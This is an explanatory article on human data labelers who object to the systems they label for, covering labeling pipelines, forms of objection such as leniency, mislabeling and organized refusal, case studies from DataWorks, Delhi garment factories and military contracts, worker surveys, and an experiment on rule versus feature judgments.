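# When data labelers object to the system they are labeling for

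## How labels are made, and what it means to object to the task

Data labeling means attaching judgments to raw material, such as photographs or text, so that a machine learning system can learn from them or its makers can test it. A labeler may draw a box around a pedestrian in a street scene, mark a social media post as hateful, or pick the better of two chatbot answers. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) also counts producing new data, such as writing a caption for a video. AI models now do some of this work alongside people.

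The requester is the company or researcher who commissions labels for a system. An objector is a labeler who disapproves of that system's purpose. For example, a person labeling posts for a hate speech filter may think the filter will silence legitimate speech, and a person labeling aerial footage may not want to help build a weapon. Objectors can respond in several ways, and their responses matter to anyone who relies on the finished system, because it learns from the labels they submit.

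### One post on its way to a filter

Suppose a social media company wants software that finds hateful posts so that it can remove them. Its staff first write a guideline, the rules for labeling posts, usually based on the company's content policy. Then they recruit labelers and fill a queue with posts. One post contains a slur, and nothing on the screen shows who wrote it. A labeler reads the post, compares it with the guideline and clicks "hateful" or "not hateful". Two other labelers do the same without seeing the first answer.

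The requester also checks the labelers. A common method is to mix in gold items, whose correct labels the requester already knows, and flag anyone whose accuracy on them falls below a threshold. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) includes this method in its outline of a labeling pipeline. An aggregation rule then turns several labels for one post into a single label. With a majority vote, two clicks on "hateful" outweigh one on "not hateful". The post and its final label go into the training data, and the filter learns to give similar labels to posts that no person has read.

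In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) ran the labeling part of such a pipeline to audit Twitter. They used Twitter's own hateful conduct policy as the definition and sampled 540,000 tweets from a single day in 2022. Each tweet received three independent labels from trained native speakers. They estimated that only 0.29% of tweets were hateful. Even the trained labelers agreed only moderately on which posts were hateful and which were merely offensive.

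Practice varies more elsewhere. In *Web(er) of Hate*, Wang, Caines and Hutchings (2025) surveyed 135 datasets of hateful or abusive text and found that 48 used a simple majority rule, while 27 brought in extra labelers to settle disagreements. For 69 datasets, about half, the creators reported no quality checks or described them unclearly. Anyone who downloads one of those 69 cannot tell whether the behavior of individual labelers was checked.

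### When the label is a preference

Chatbots learn partly from a different kind of label. The labeler sees a prompt and two answers and chooses one. Each record in the resulting preference data holds the prompt, the preferred answer and the rejected one. Lodoen and Orchard (2025), in *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe how people give feedback, a reward model generalizes from it, and developers use the reward model to adjust the chatbot.

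A reward model gives each answer a number. In the usual version, the Bradley–Terry model, the difference between two numbers fixes the probability that a labeler prefers one answer to the other:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores of the two answers. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the labelers' choices as likely as possible. Developers then train the chatbot to produce answers that score well.

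The scores are based only on the labelers' comparisons. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), the reward represents whatever aspects of an answer the labeler is using. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that if labelers are swayed by a confident tone, confidence raises the scores of even wrong answers. Similarly, if labelers who distrust the product kept choosing its most cautious answers, caution would raise scores, and the records would not show why. One such labeler might not stand out, because labelers often disagree anyway. Lodoen and Orchard report that the labelers OpenAI selected for their high agreement still agreed with each other only 76% of the time, and that Anthropic observed 63% agreement among its own.

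### Five reasons why two labelers differ

In the earlier example of the post with the slur, the first labeler marks it "hateful" and the second marks it "not hateful". The second labeler may have hit the wrong button, or may have been making little effort and clicked "not hateful" for every post. On a random sample of tweets like Tonneau and colleagues', that would have been right more than 99% of the time. *A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2023) describes a subtler shortcut, in which people scan comments for curse words and miss abuse that contains none.

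Third, the item may be ambiguous. Some groups have reclaimed slurs used against them, and *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) uses this case to show that a labeler may need to know who is speaking. If the labelers don't know, both are guessing. Fourth, the two labelers may have all the facts and sincerely disagree about whether the post is abusive. Fifth, the second labeler may think the post is clearly hateful under the guideline but mark it "not hateful" out of opposition to the filter.

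All five leave the same entry in the dataset. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) observes that labelers don't usually record which rule they relied on. They don't usually record their motives either.

Published lists of reasons for disagreement cover the first four fairly well and leave out the fifth. Harvey and colleagues drew on 132 papers and ten interviews to identify error, ambiguity, impossibility (the item lacks the needed information), subjectivity, and a mismatch between the labeler and the kind of person the requester wanted. An earlier scheme by Sandri and colleagues, which *Beyond Consensus* (2026) summarizes, lists sloppiness, ambiguity, missing information and subjectivity. Zhang and colleagues come nearest to the fifth with their entry on beliefs. Their example is a sports fan who finds an insult to a favorite team toxic and an insult to its rival harmless. But that fan's view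 is about the content of the comment, whereas an objector's is about the system, so an objector may find a post repellent and still not want software to delete it.

The omission has practical consequences. Harvey and colleagues suggest retraining labelers, giving them feedback or filtering them out to address errors, and improving the instructions or revising the set of labels to address subjectivity. Neither retraining nor a clearer guideline would do much about a labeler who already understands the guideline but objects to the task.

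### Objecting without changing a label

Objection is an attitude toward a system's purpose, so a labeler can object and still label every item correctly. An objector may need the money and fear losing the job. *The Secret Life of Data Labelers*, a summary of The Verge's interviews with more than two dozen labelers, notes that workers who make too many mistakes may be out of work. An objector may also take pride in careful work, or reason that the company will build the filter anyway and an inaccurate one would do more harm. A requester therefore cannot count objectors by counting wrong labels. Slips and hard cases are so common that a wrong label is weak evidence of objection.

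Labelers also have to know, or at least suspect, the purpose before they can object to it, and often they do not. Privacy International's *Humans in the AI loop* draws on the same reporting by The Verge to describe workers in Kenya who labeled data for projects with code names such as "Crab Generation" and did not know what their labels were for.

Complaints about pay and conditions are separate from objections to the system being built, even when they are collective and public. In May 2024, 97 data labelers, content moderators and other AI workers in Nairobi wrote an open letter to President Biden. According to Privacy International, their demands concerned exploitation and abuse, including working through hours of violent material for less than two dollars an hour. A labeler could sign such a letter while approving of every system the work went into, or could be well paid and still object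 to the system.

### What an objector can do

The mildest response is quiet leniency, in which the labeler gives close cases the benefit of the doubt because of what the label will be used for, and does not say so. When the slur comes from an unknown writer, a lenient labeler assumes that the writer belongs to the group and clicks "not hateful". Anyone could defend that label, so the leniency shows only across many close cases, and the labeler may not be fully aware of it.

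Strategic mislabeling goes further, because the labeler gives labels they believe are wrong in order to change the resulting system. They can do this even with posts that are unquestionably hateful. The labeler's own belief about the correct answer distinguishes this from leniency, and nobody else can observe that belief directly.

In organized refusal, labelers openly and jointly decline the work or set conditions for doing it, so the requester knows about the dispute and can respond.

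An objector can also quit, and some research projects explicitly allow it. Wang and colleagues mention datasets whose creators let labelers leave at any time. The labels don't show that anyone quit, because someone else takes over the remaining posts. But if enough objectors leave, the remaining labelers will be more comfortable with the purpose than the original group was, and their agreement with one another may look like an improvement in quality.

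| Response | Open or hidden | Alone or together | What reaches the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet leniency | Hidden | Usually alone | Close cases that lean one way |
| Strategic mislabeling | Hidden | Alone or coordinated | Wrong labels, possibly on clear cases too |
| Organized refusal | Open | Together | Missing or delayed labels |
| Quitting | Reason often unstated | Usually alone | No trace; others label the items |

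The boundaries are not strict. A single labeler can openly tell a manager they won't work on a project, and several can agree in private to be lenient. *The Secret Life of Data Labelers* describes clandestine WhatsApp groups where labelers could make such agreements, though the members it describes were trading tips on finding good jobs and getting around platform rules.

### Which deviating labels are errors

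Whether a lenient label is wrong depends on what the requester asked for. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two kinds of guideline. A descriptive guideline invites labelers to give their own views, so the dataset works like a survey. A prescriptive guideline sets out one view and tells labelers to apply it even if they disagree.

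The researchers tested the difference between descriptive and prescriptive labeling with 60 crowdworkers in three groups of 20. All three groups labeled the same 200 Twitter posts, chosen because they had divided earlier labelers. The descriptive group answered the question "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" The prescriptive group answered "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" with detailed criteria to consult. A control group got the second question with only a short definition. The researchers measured agreement with kappa, a statistic that is 0 when people agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they agree completely. Kappa was 0.20 in the descriptive group, 0.78 in the prescriptive group and 0.15 in the control group.

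Telling people to be objective seems to have achieved little until they had detailed rules to apply. This suggests that detailed guidelines leave objectors much less room for leniency than sparse ones, although nobody in the experiment was asked about objections to the task. Harvey and colleagues stress that high agreement does not prove the labels are correct, because labelers can share the same misreading.

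Under a prescriptive guideline, a label that breaks the rules is an error whatever the labeler's motive. Röttger and colleagues treat disagreement in this setting as a sign that labelers misapplied the guideline or that the guideline was inadequate. An objector who deliberately gives a wrong label is misapplying the guideline. Where the guideline doesn't cover a case, however, a lenient label is as legitimate as a strict one.

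Under a descriptive guideline, a sincere label cannot be an error, however unusual. An insincere label is still a false report of what the labeler thinks, but the requester has no independent answer to compare it with. *In Search of Ambiguity* (2021) makes the general point that when many answers are valid, bad-faith work becomes hard to detect.

A hate speech filter normally needs a prescriptive dataset, because the company wants one policy applied throughout. *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2023) says the same of content moderation systems in general. Many datasets were built without a clear choice between the two kinds. Röttger and colleagues reviewed eleven and could not assign two of them to either kind, including the one from which they drew their 200 posts. With such data, there may be no answer to whether a lenient label was a mistake.

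### Errors that scatter and errors that lean

Random errors vary unpredictably, while systematic errors favor one direction. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) defines systematic error as a consistent and predictable departure from what the labels are supposed to measure. Slips are mostly random, but leniency and strategic mislabeling are systematic because they are meant to favor one outcome. Some systematic errors are unrelated to objection. In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) list missing expertise and ideological bias among the stable traits that can skew a person's labels.

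The distinction matters when labels are decided by majority vote. If three labelers each get 20% of posts wrong, independently of one another, the majority is wrong on about 10% of posts. With five such labelers it is wrong on about 6%, because random errors partly cancel. If one of the three is replaced by an objector who marks everything "not hateful", the vote is wrong on 36% of hateful posts, since it fails whenever either of the other two is wrong, and on 4% of harmless posts, where it fails only when both are wrong. Few objectors would be so crude, but a milder lean would also make the filter miss more hate and flag fewer innocent posts.

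Adding more labelers helps only if they do not share the same bias. Suppose each labeler has a 60% chance of choosing the lenient answer on a certain type of hateful post. A majority vote among three labelers gives the lenient answer 65% of the time, and a vote among five gives it 68% of the time. Labeling more posts does not help either, because the filter learns the biased standard more precisely.

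Reidsma and Carletta (2008), in *Reliability Measurement without Limits*, showed how labeling errors affect a model trained on them. They generated 3,000 artificial items with known correct labels, corrupted the labels to imitate a human labeler, and trained a neural network on 2,000 of the items. They tested it on the other 1,000 against both the corrupted and the correct labels. When the corruption was random, the network did better against the correct labels, since the errors had no pattern for it to learn. When the simulated labeler overused one label, the network learned to overuse it too. At low levels of agreement, it then scored better against the corrupted labels than against the correct ones. If the items gave only weak clues to the right answer, this could happen even with a kappa above 0.8, a level that researchers in the field commonly took as a guarantee of sound data.

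The data were artificial and very simple, so the size of the effect may not carry over to a real filter, but the mechanism probably does. If a company tests its filter on labels from the same lenient people who labeled the training data, the filter will score well partly because it reproduces their leniency.

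## What labelers have done and said: cases, interviews and surveys

DataWorks is a small data services business inside the Georgia Institute of Technology. It hires adults from communities that have had little access to computing careers, and pays them a salary with health insurance to clean and label data for outside clients. Its workers twice stopped a labeling project, partly because they feared that someone would use the finished system against Black people. DiSalvo, Rothschild and colleagues (2024), who are among the researchers who run DataWorks, describe both stoppages in *When Workers Want to Say No*. The lead author sat in on staff meetings and read the workers' weekly reflections, but the workers did not help write the paper.

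### Two stoppages at DataWorks

A few months before the project, the workers had attended weekly workshops on machine learning for about three and a half months. They practiced asking what a dataset could support and how someone might misuse it. In one exercise, the group discussed whether an imaginary app that diagnosed insect bites from photographs would work on all skin tones.

Then a computing researcher at another institution asked DataWorks to label whether short statements were examples of African American Vernacular English (AAVE). Some statements came from sites such as Twitter and Quora, and an algorithm had generated the others. The researcher wanted to find out how well the algorithm imitated AAVE so that it could be improved. The researcher chose DataWorks over an online crowdwork platform because its workers, all of them Black Americans at the time, were familiar with the language.

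The workers doubted that there was a single African American vernacular and said they could judge only the Southern variety. Many of the statements were offensive, mostly sexual but some homophobic or anti-Asian, and the workers asked the client to deal with this. They also began to question the project itself, asking, "Who really wants to be able to identify Black speakers?" Several concluded that "this could be misused in a way that will hurt my community". They requested a meeting with the client, and everyone at DataWorks agreed to pause the work.

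At the meeting, the graduate student leading the work, who was not a person of color and had little experience of talking about race, explained that the study would show how inadequate current AAVE algorithms were. This did not reassure the workers. They suggested that a Black researcher would be better placed to do the study. They also thought the team should look for a better way to generate AAVE instead of reviewing an algorithm it already knew to be flawed. The student took these points back to the lab, and the project stayed on hold.

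Several weeks later the student returned with changes. A filter would remove profanity before the statements reached the workers. The answer form, which had offered only "correct" and "incorrect", now included "concerning", with a promise that the research team would follow up on anything marked that way. A text box let workers explain their answers. The workers then completed the first batch. DataWorks had paid their normal wages throughout the pause.

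The new "concerning" option let workers record a worry about a statement separately from their judgment of whether it was right. On the old form, a worker could express that worry only by giving a label they did not believe or leaving the item out. DiSalvo and colleagues give no figures on how often workers chose the new option.

Work stopped a second time several months later, when the next batch still contained profanity. Some of the workers were new and had heard about the first batch from colleagues, but nobody had told them how the work might help their community. This time the lead investigator came to see them. She was a person of color and an immigrant, though not Black, and she told them the study was meant to produce technology that included many dialects. She proposed stricter filtering, a Black graduate student as the main researcher, and translation work in addition to the labeling.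 She also invited the workers to write a data use agreement, which she would sign.

The workers declined to do the translations because they knew only a Southern dialect, "could not represent all Black people", and thought their translations would bias the data. One of the new workers was insulted by the offer of a different student, because it implied that the complaint was about the researcher's race rather than the data and its purpose. Colleagues who had earlier asked for a different student explained why, and the change went ahead. The workers finished the project only after the client had removed the offensive statements and signed their agreement on what the data could and could not be used for.

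DiSalvo and colleagues concede that such an agreement is nearly impossible to enforce. DataWorks has since declined several other AAVE projects. It also began promoting workers to manager, starting with one of those who had resisted the project most strongly.

This was organized refusal, but it is unclear how much of it was due to the project's purpose. The second batch still contained the kind of material the workers had complained about months before, so it is uncertain whether fear of misuse alone would have stopped the work. The objectors who turned down the translations did so because they thought they would do them badly, which suggests that people can oppose a project and still care about the quality of its data.

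Few other labelers could have done the same. The DataWorks staff knew what the client wanted, could question the client in person, and lost no pay when they stopped. They had also just spent months discussing harmful uses of data. Even there, the stoppages forced managers to reschedule other work and made them worry about income, and the workers were aware of these problems.

### Head cameras in two garment factories

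In late March and early April 2026, a team from the startup Egolab.AI arrived each morning at two garment factories near Delhi and fitted tailors and other workers with head-mounted cameras. Robotics companies want this kind of footage because it shows how skilled hands move from the wearer's point of view. The India Forum's *AI Needs Human Hands. Indian Workers Resist* (2026), a reprint of an openDemocracy report, draws on interviews with 20 workers, whose names the reporter changed. These workers were supplying recordings, another kind of training data, rather than labels.

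Nobody told the workers plainly what the recordings were for. Human resources staff at one factory said that clients would see the quality of the work and place more orders, which would lead to pay rises. At the other, a supervisor told a tailor named Sonu Kumar that the recordings were for "training", without saying who or what would be trained. Some managers did not know either. The workers suspected AI. Ankush Yadav, a young tailor, and his friends pried open the cameras, put the memory cards into their phones and found three-minute clips of their hands, their work and their conversations.

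Workers asked if they could take the cameras off, without success. Some then quietly stopped wearing them, and others kept taking them off and putting them back on to make the footage useless. One manager recalled that "not even one worker wore it all eight hours". The trial ended at both factories after two weeks. None of the companies involved answered openDemocracy's questions, and its report does not establish why the trial ended.

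Some of the workers were probably refusing to train their replacements. The same manager remembered them contradicting the official explanation and insisting that the cameras were for AI. But they had other reasons too. The headsets became hot and caused headaches, and Veena Devi said she removed hers because it hurt. The cameras also picked up private talk. Egolab offered factory owners free reports on how workers used their time, and one sample report included a complaint that 51% of idle time went on socializing. Kumar said he would rather not wear a camera to train a robot, but only after hearing that this might be its purpose.

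Workers were also in dispute over wages. Strikes spread through the area during the trial, and one morning more than a thousand workers at one of the factories refused to go in. They returned after the company agreed to raise pay in line with a new minimum wage. Filming continued for another day or two, with less and less cooperation. The workers' greater confidence, the failing trial and management's bigger problems may all have helped end the filming.

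Like strategic mislabeling, the workers' tactic was meant to spoil the data, but it is much easier to notice. A recording that keeps stopping has obvious gaps, and a buyer can throw it away. Leaving the camera running and sewing each seam slightly wrong would have been closer to false labeling, but openDemocracy mentions nobody who tried that.

Other companies ask data workers for recordings of their own faces and voices. Oyange, of the African Content Moderators Union in Kenya, writes that workers often have to submit images, voice recordings and biometric data for training AI models, and argues that this breaches data protection law. In Chile, Susana Opazo has written about filming her own housework to train robots. Neither account shows what happens when workers refuse. Oyange's legal argument does suggest that these workers have a claim that people who label pictures of strangers lack.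 European law requires companies to collect personal data for a specified purpose, so people who supply their own faces or voices have a legal reason to ask what that purpose is.

### Tire tracks in a desert

Krystal Kauffman joined Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, in 2015. Kauffman had studied geology and was pleased to find a requester called GeoHIVE that paid people to mark objects in satellite and aerial images. For several years the objects included nesting cranes, whales, solar panels and Galapagos tortoises. Kauffman (2026) recalls in *Done Data Work?* that GeoHIVE then changed the instructions and asked workers to mark border crossings. The examples showed footpaths and single tire tracks in a sandy landscape, with no location or explanation. A set of 10 to 15 images paid between 25 and 65 cents.

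Kauffman completed a few sets, then stopped taking GeoHIVE work. Kauffman later looked into the requester and found that it belonged to Maxar Intelligence, a satellite company with contracts from the US Department of Homeland Security and the Department of Defense. That does not establish who used the border images or why, and Kauffman accepts that the project may have been a good one. In an earlier article for the Stanford Social Innovation Review, Kauffman and Adrienne Williams asked whether the system was meant to find refugees in order to help them or to capture them.

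This is the clearest individual example of a labeler who quit because of what a system might be for. The requester, GeoHIVE, would have learned little from Kauffman's quitting, because it would have received a few sets of ordinary labels and then none. Withholding the purpose did not prevent the objection, but Kauffman had no evidence about the client when deciding to quit and had to guess from the content of the examples.

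Kauffman wrote this account years after the event and now campaigns for data workers. The details about the task are specific enough to be credible, but they come from one person, and others may have seen the same tire tracks and kept working. Kauffman says that other workers also started investigating GeoHIVE, but doesn't say how many of them stopped.

### Clients the labelers could not name

Many labelers see nothing in their tasks that hints at what the system is for. In 2017 Google was helping the Pentagon with Project Maven, which used AI to analyze drone video and needed labeled examples of buildings, trees and other objects. The Intercept (2019) reported that Google sent images and instructions to a company called CrowdFlower, later Figure Eight, which passed the work to people on its online platform. Will Pleskow, an account executive at Figure Eight, confirmed that the labelers did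 not know they were working for Google or for the military.

Google's own staff did know once the contract became public. Some quit, many others protested, and Google announced that it would not renew the contract. At Figure Eight, Pleskow said in September 2018 that he was unaware of any discontent or ethical concerns among the labelers. This is weak evidence that they approved, because they worked alone, scattered across several countries, and even those who read the news could not easily tell whether they had labeled the images in question. Pleskow, an account executive, may also have been the wrong person to ask.

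Figure Eight also offered labeling for driverless cars, and labeling for Maven may have looked much the same, which would make it difficult for labelers to work out the purpose from the task. One former worker told The Intercept that workers usually got a technical reason, such as that their boxes would help machines recognize a product, but not the name of the company receiving the data. Another said that the platform named the client in only a few cases, typically academic studies.

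In the Pulitzer Center's *Gig Workers in Africa Have Been Helping the US Military* (2026), reporters from the Bureau of Investigative Journalism found $17 million in US military contracts awarded to Appen, an Australian data company, between 2005 and 2020. Two of the contracts mentioned the Somali language. The reporters spoke to Ismail, who had left Somalia as a child and transcribed Somali recordings for Appen while living in a refugee camp in Kenya. He and his friends used to ask one another what the recordings were for, but they never found out. The reporters could not establish whether his tasks were connected to the military.

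The reporters said that countless workers may have unknowingly served the US military, but Kauffman presents this investigation as proof that they did. Appen's own managers were also uncertain. One who ran teams of Somali workers said he generally thought of the military projects as useful and peaceful, but once he felt as if he were part of a war and could not get answers to his questions.

The same bureau also reported in 2024 that gig workers in East Africa and South Asia had helped build facial recognition systems without knowing that these would be used to suppress dissent in Russia. The Global Investigative Journalism Network's *Tips to Investigate AI Labor Abuses in the Global South* describes their tasks as uploading photos, labeling images and drawing rectangles around people in security camera footage.

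This secrecy appears to be common. Pleskow said of Figure Eight's clients that "most of the time, it's kept anonymous". The Bureau of Investigative Journalism calls it standard industry practice not to give gig workers full details of the purpose of their work. Requesters on Mechanical Turk can stay completely anonymous, according to Kauffman and Williams. These statements agree with one another and with the code-named projects in Kenya, but they are impressions from people who know the industry. Estimating how common the secrecy is would require a sample of tasks and a record of what each requester told the labelers, which none of these sources has.

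It would also need to distinguish between several kinds of secrecy. A requester may reveal the technical goal but conceal the client, or name a client that will later sell the data to someone else. Appen sold datasets to outside buyers, so a description that was true at the time of labeling might not have covered every later use.

### What US data workers say they are building

The largest set of answers comes from two advocacy organizations, the Alphabet Workers Union, which is part of the Communications Workers of America (CWA), and the nonprofit TechEquity. They surveyed 160 data workers in the United States between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them. Alphabet Workers Union (2025) announced the results that September. Most questions were about working conditions, but some were about the effects of AI.

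In AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, 52% of the workers said they believed they were training AI to replace other people's jobs, and 36% thought they were training it to replace their own. Many were worried about the effects of AI on society:

| Concern | Share of surveyed workers |
|---|---|
| Spread of disinformation | 74% |
| Job displacement | 60% |
| Surveillance | 54% |
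| Suppression of free speech | 47% |

The organizers tested the questionnaire on union members, posted it on social media and circulated it through worker networks. People with complaints were probably more likely to see it and answer it. A random sample of 160 would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points around 52%, but these respondents were volunteers, so the true share among all US data workers could be much further from 52% than that. The survey does show that people working for many different vendors have these worries, since the respondents named 28.

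The answers also do not measure objection. Some people who predict that a system will replace workers may not mind. A labeler can also worry about AI surveillance in general without opposing the particular system they are labeling for. For example, someone who rates search results could be very worried about facial recognition but happy with their own work.

In interviews, some workers raised concerns about the systems they were labeling for. A worker for the platform Outlier said of the work, "it's going to apply to warfare, the police state, which I don't support". A Mechanical Turk worker wanted to be sure the end product was nothing horrible, and asked, "I've labeled satellite images, and what are those used for?" Another worker, who was training a model to do a recruiter's job, felt they were helping to eliminate recruiters. All three seem to have done the work. Others were less worried,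 including a senior rater who thought AI was great and could never replace their own skills.

The survey also points to many reasons for bad labels that are unrelated to a system's purpose. About 69% of respondents had to meet an estimated time for each task, and more than half of those said the time was often too short for accurate work. One worker described being paid for five minutes to check a video that could last three hours. Only 15% thought their training was highly effective. About half the group also worried about surveillance, but if a requester found errors in the group's labels, the obvious first explanation would be rushed work and poor training.

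### What crowdworkers think of beating the checks

Bates, Gerakopoulou and Checco (2023), in *Addressing labour exploitation in the data science pipeline*, asked 20 US crowdworkers about a more combative approach. Two of the three researchers had helped propose a browser add-on that would warn workers when a question was probably a gold item, meaning a hidden test. They meant it to help people who lose pay after failing one. It would also help a strategic mislabeler, who could answer the tests honestly and mislabel everything else.

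Of the 20, four were mostly positive, nine had mixed feelings and seven were mostly negative. Some called it cheating. One had written a similar script when new to the work, and other crowdworkers had thrown him out of an online community for it. Several worried about data quality and sided with the requesters, even though most of the group complained of low pay. Others feared Amazon, or expected requesters to respond with tougher checks or leave the platform. The ten who also discussed a worker-owned cooperative generally liked that idea much better.

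These results suggest that many crowdworkers would disapprove of deliberately false labels, and that an objector who tried to recruit colleagues on a forum could meet resistance. But the interviews were about pay and unfair rejections. A worker who thinks it is wrong to deceive a university researcher over a few cents might think differently about mislabeling data for a system that tracks refugees.

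The setting may also have encouraged respectable answers. Bates and colleagues paid the workers through Mechanical Turk after each interview and could see their worker IDs. They note that interviewees might have held back for fear of losing the payment or being flagged. The interviews are also fairly old. One interviewee talked about preparations for the 2020 presidential election, which came well before the boom in chatbot work.

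### What labelers' organizations ask for

If many labelers objected strongly to the purpose of the systems they label for, we might expect organized labelers to include those objections in their demands. They do, but mostly as secondary demands.

The Data Labelers Association in Kenya represents people who label data, moderate content and transcribe recordings. According to Computer Weekly's *Kenyan AI workers form Data Labelers Association*, it began with plans for mental health support, legal help in disputes over pay and employment, professional development and collective bargaining. It has since been working with Kenyan ministries and a human rights organization to draft a code of conduct for employers, according to WageIndicator's *Data Labelers Association speaks up for invisible workers*. AFP (2025) reports that the draft code includes a contract with equitable pay, freedom of association,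 breaks, and psychological support for people exposed to harmful material. Koebler (2026) reports in *'AI Is African Intelligence'* that the group's aims include better pay, benefits, mental health services and an end to harsh non-disclosure agreements.

Its president, Joan Kinyua, has gone further in interviews. In *Human Capital* (Kinyua, 2026), she talks mostly about hours, pay, legal protection and the power of technology companies. But when asked about changes, she first says she wants to know who she is working for, what technology she is helping to make and whether it is supposed to help people. She mentions a colleague at Tech for Animals who learns what the AI is for and takes part in decisions. She told the Bureau of Investigative Journalism that workers may discover that a project endangered others or conflicted with their own morals or culture, and then keep blaming themselves.

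The association's leader cares about what the labeling is used for, while the published descriptions of its program concentrate on employment. Ending non-disclosure agreements would help with both, because workers could speak openly about unpaid wages and share what they knew about the purpose of an unexplained project.

Data Workers United, a new international network, held its first event online in late November 2026, with more than a hundred participants. Dachwitz (2026), in *Datenarbeiter:innen hinter KI vereinen ihre Kräfte* ("Data workers behind AI join forces"), reports that participants asked for visibility and recognition. Over the next two years, the network plans to offer training, put workers in contact with each other and support labor disputes. It hopes to hold a global congress in the fall of 2027. Milagros Miceli of the Distributed AI Research Institute, one of the two organizations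 behind the network, summed up its aims as pay, protection and respect. Those aims could include a right to refuse work on particular systems, but the plans Dachwitz describes do not mention one.

The American unions have a similar emphasis. AWU-CWA and TechEquity recommend fair wages, clear performance measures, proper training and mental health protection. They call for transparency about matters such as how long a project will last and how much the client pays, and they also want workers to be free to voice concerns in public. The gains they report are also about employment, including a 2023 raise for Google raters from as little as $10 an hour to $14.

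Many members may still object to what they build. A union needs demands that most of its members share, and nearly all of them want to be paid properly, but they may disagree about policing or the military. Members who don't know who the client is also have little to organize against. Those who depend on the work for rent may reasonably want a secure contract before they question the work's purpose. DataWorks fits that last explanation, since its staff kept receiving their salaries during the dispute, but the case was too unusual in other ways to settle the matter.

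### Why false labels are missing from these accounts

Nobody in these sources admits to strategic mislabeling. The closest case is the Delhi workers, who interrupted recordings. This could mean the practice is rare, as the crowdworkers' dislike of cheating and the DataWorks staff's care over translations also suggest.

But people who deliberately submit false labels have strong reasons to keep quiet. In the AWU-CWA and TechEquity survey, 31% of the workers had been suspended from a job at some point, and 88% of those received no pay during the suspension. Workers who admit to false labeling could lose their accounts or be threatened with legal action under a non-disclosure agreement. Admitting it could also defeat the purpose, because a requester who learned which labels were false could remove them. Quiet leniency is even less likely to come up in an interview, since the labeler may not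 think of it as something to admit.

The interviewers mostly asked about other things, such as wages, secrecy and treatment by employers, and none of them examined the labels. DiSalvo and colleagues do not compare the AAVE labels from before and after the negotiations, and nobody checked whether Kauffman marked the last desert images differently from the first pictures of cranes. To find out whether labelers' views of a system's purpose affect how they label, researchers would have to give the same items to people who have been told different things about what the labels are for.

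## Experiments on whether purpose changes the work

One labeling experiment comes close to that design, although it varied the question people answered, and participants were not told what their answers were for. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) asked some people whether a picture or comment had certain features, and others whether it broke a rule against those features. The people who judged rule-breaking were more lenient.

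### Spotting features and judging violations

The researchers wrote four fictional codes, each banning three features, and gathered 2,000 pictures or comments for each code. They recruited labelers in the United States and Canada through Mechanical Turk. For every item, 20 people answered each version of the question.

Under the pet code, for example, a dog is unsuitable for an apartment building if it is large, badly groomed or aggressive-looking. One group, which never saw the code, looked at a photo of a dog and answered a yes-or-no question about each feature. The researchers counted a yes to any question as a violation. The other group read the code, said whether the dog violated it, and then marked which features justified their answer. Since the code bans only those features, both methods should produce the same number of violations.

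The group judging the rule found fewer violations in all four settings. The gaps below are percentage-point differences between the groups in the share of labelers whose answers amounted to a violation.

| Setting | Banned features | Average gap in either direction | Average drop when people judged the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dress code | High skin exposure; text or images on clothing; short shorts or skirt | About 10 | Under 8 |
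| School meals | High sugar; a lot of fried food; less than a full serving of fruit and vegetables | About 20 | 15 to 20 |
| Apartment pets | Large; badly groomed; looks aggressive | About 20 | 15 to 20 |
| Forum comments | Negative remarks about traits such as race or religion; threats; obscenity | About 10 | Under 8 |

A drop of 15 to 20 points means that three or four of the 20 labelers change their answer. If 12 of 20 people described a dog in a way that broke the code, perhaps only eight or nine would say it broke the code when asked directly, and a majority vote would let the dog in.

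The researchers also tested each item separately. The two groups differed significantly on 37.8% of the meals but on only 3.5% of the comments, the setting most like a hate speech filter. Among meals that had divided the people answering the feature questions, the figure was 63%. Labelers answering either question are unlikely to say that someone in a suit jacket and full-length trousers breaks the dress code, so it makes sense that the groups would differ most on disputed items. Labelers who were quietly being lenient would produce the same pattern.

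Asking three questions instead of one could itself produce more violations, because labelers have more chances to answer yes by mistake. If they do so 3% of the time, three questions produce a false violation about 9% of the time, compared with 3% for a single question. But across the four codes, the people judging the rule also reported 11 of the 12 individual features less often, so they seem to have set a higher bar even for describing what they saw.

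Balagopalan and colleagues also tested whether the rule group answered differently because they knew more about the situation, since an outfit that seems revealing in an office may be ordinary at a party. They gave a third group the feature questions with some context. For clothing, these labelers learned that the aim was to evaluate whether the outfit "could be worn in an office or school setting", and for comments, whether the text was "respectful". Their answers still differed from the rule group's in all four settings. For meals and pets, the context made no significant difference to the feature answers. For comments, it widened the gap, raising the share of items with a significant difference from about 4% to 10%.

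This suggests that a sentence of background does not by itself make labelers lenient. But the background was very mild, with no mention of a company, product or penalty, and few people would object to checking that school meals are wholesome. Telling labelers that the police will use their work might have a larger effect.

Asking whether an item complied with the code, rather than whether it violated it, made no significant difference, and neither did asking about the features before the verdict. The researchers released batches of work for one group after another and barred people from joining a second group in the same setting, which is a less reliable method than assigning each person at random. They checked that differences in age and gender could not explain the result.

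### Why people gave the benefit of the doubt

Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people weigh a wrong accusation more heavily than a wrong description of a feature, because a mistaken verdict means "potentially doing harm to another human". Someone who thinks a false accusation and a missed violation are equally bad should call a violation when they are more than half sure. If they think a false accusation is twice as bad, they should be at least two-thirds sure.

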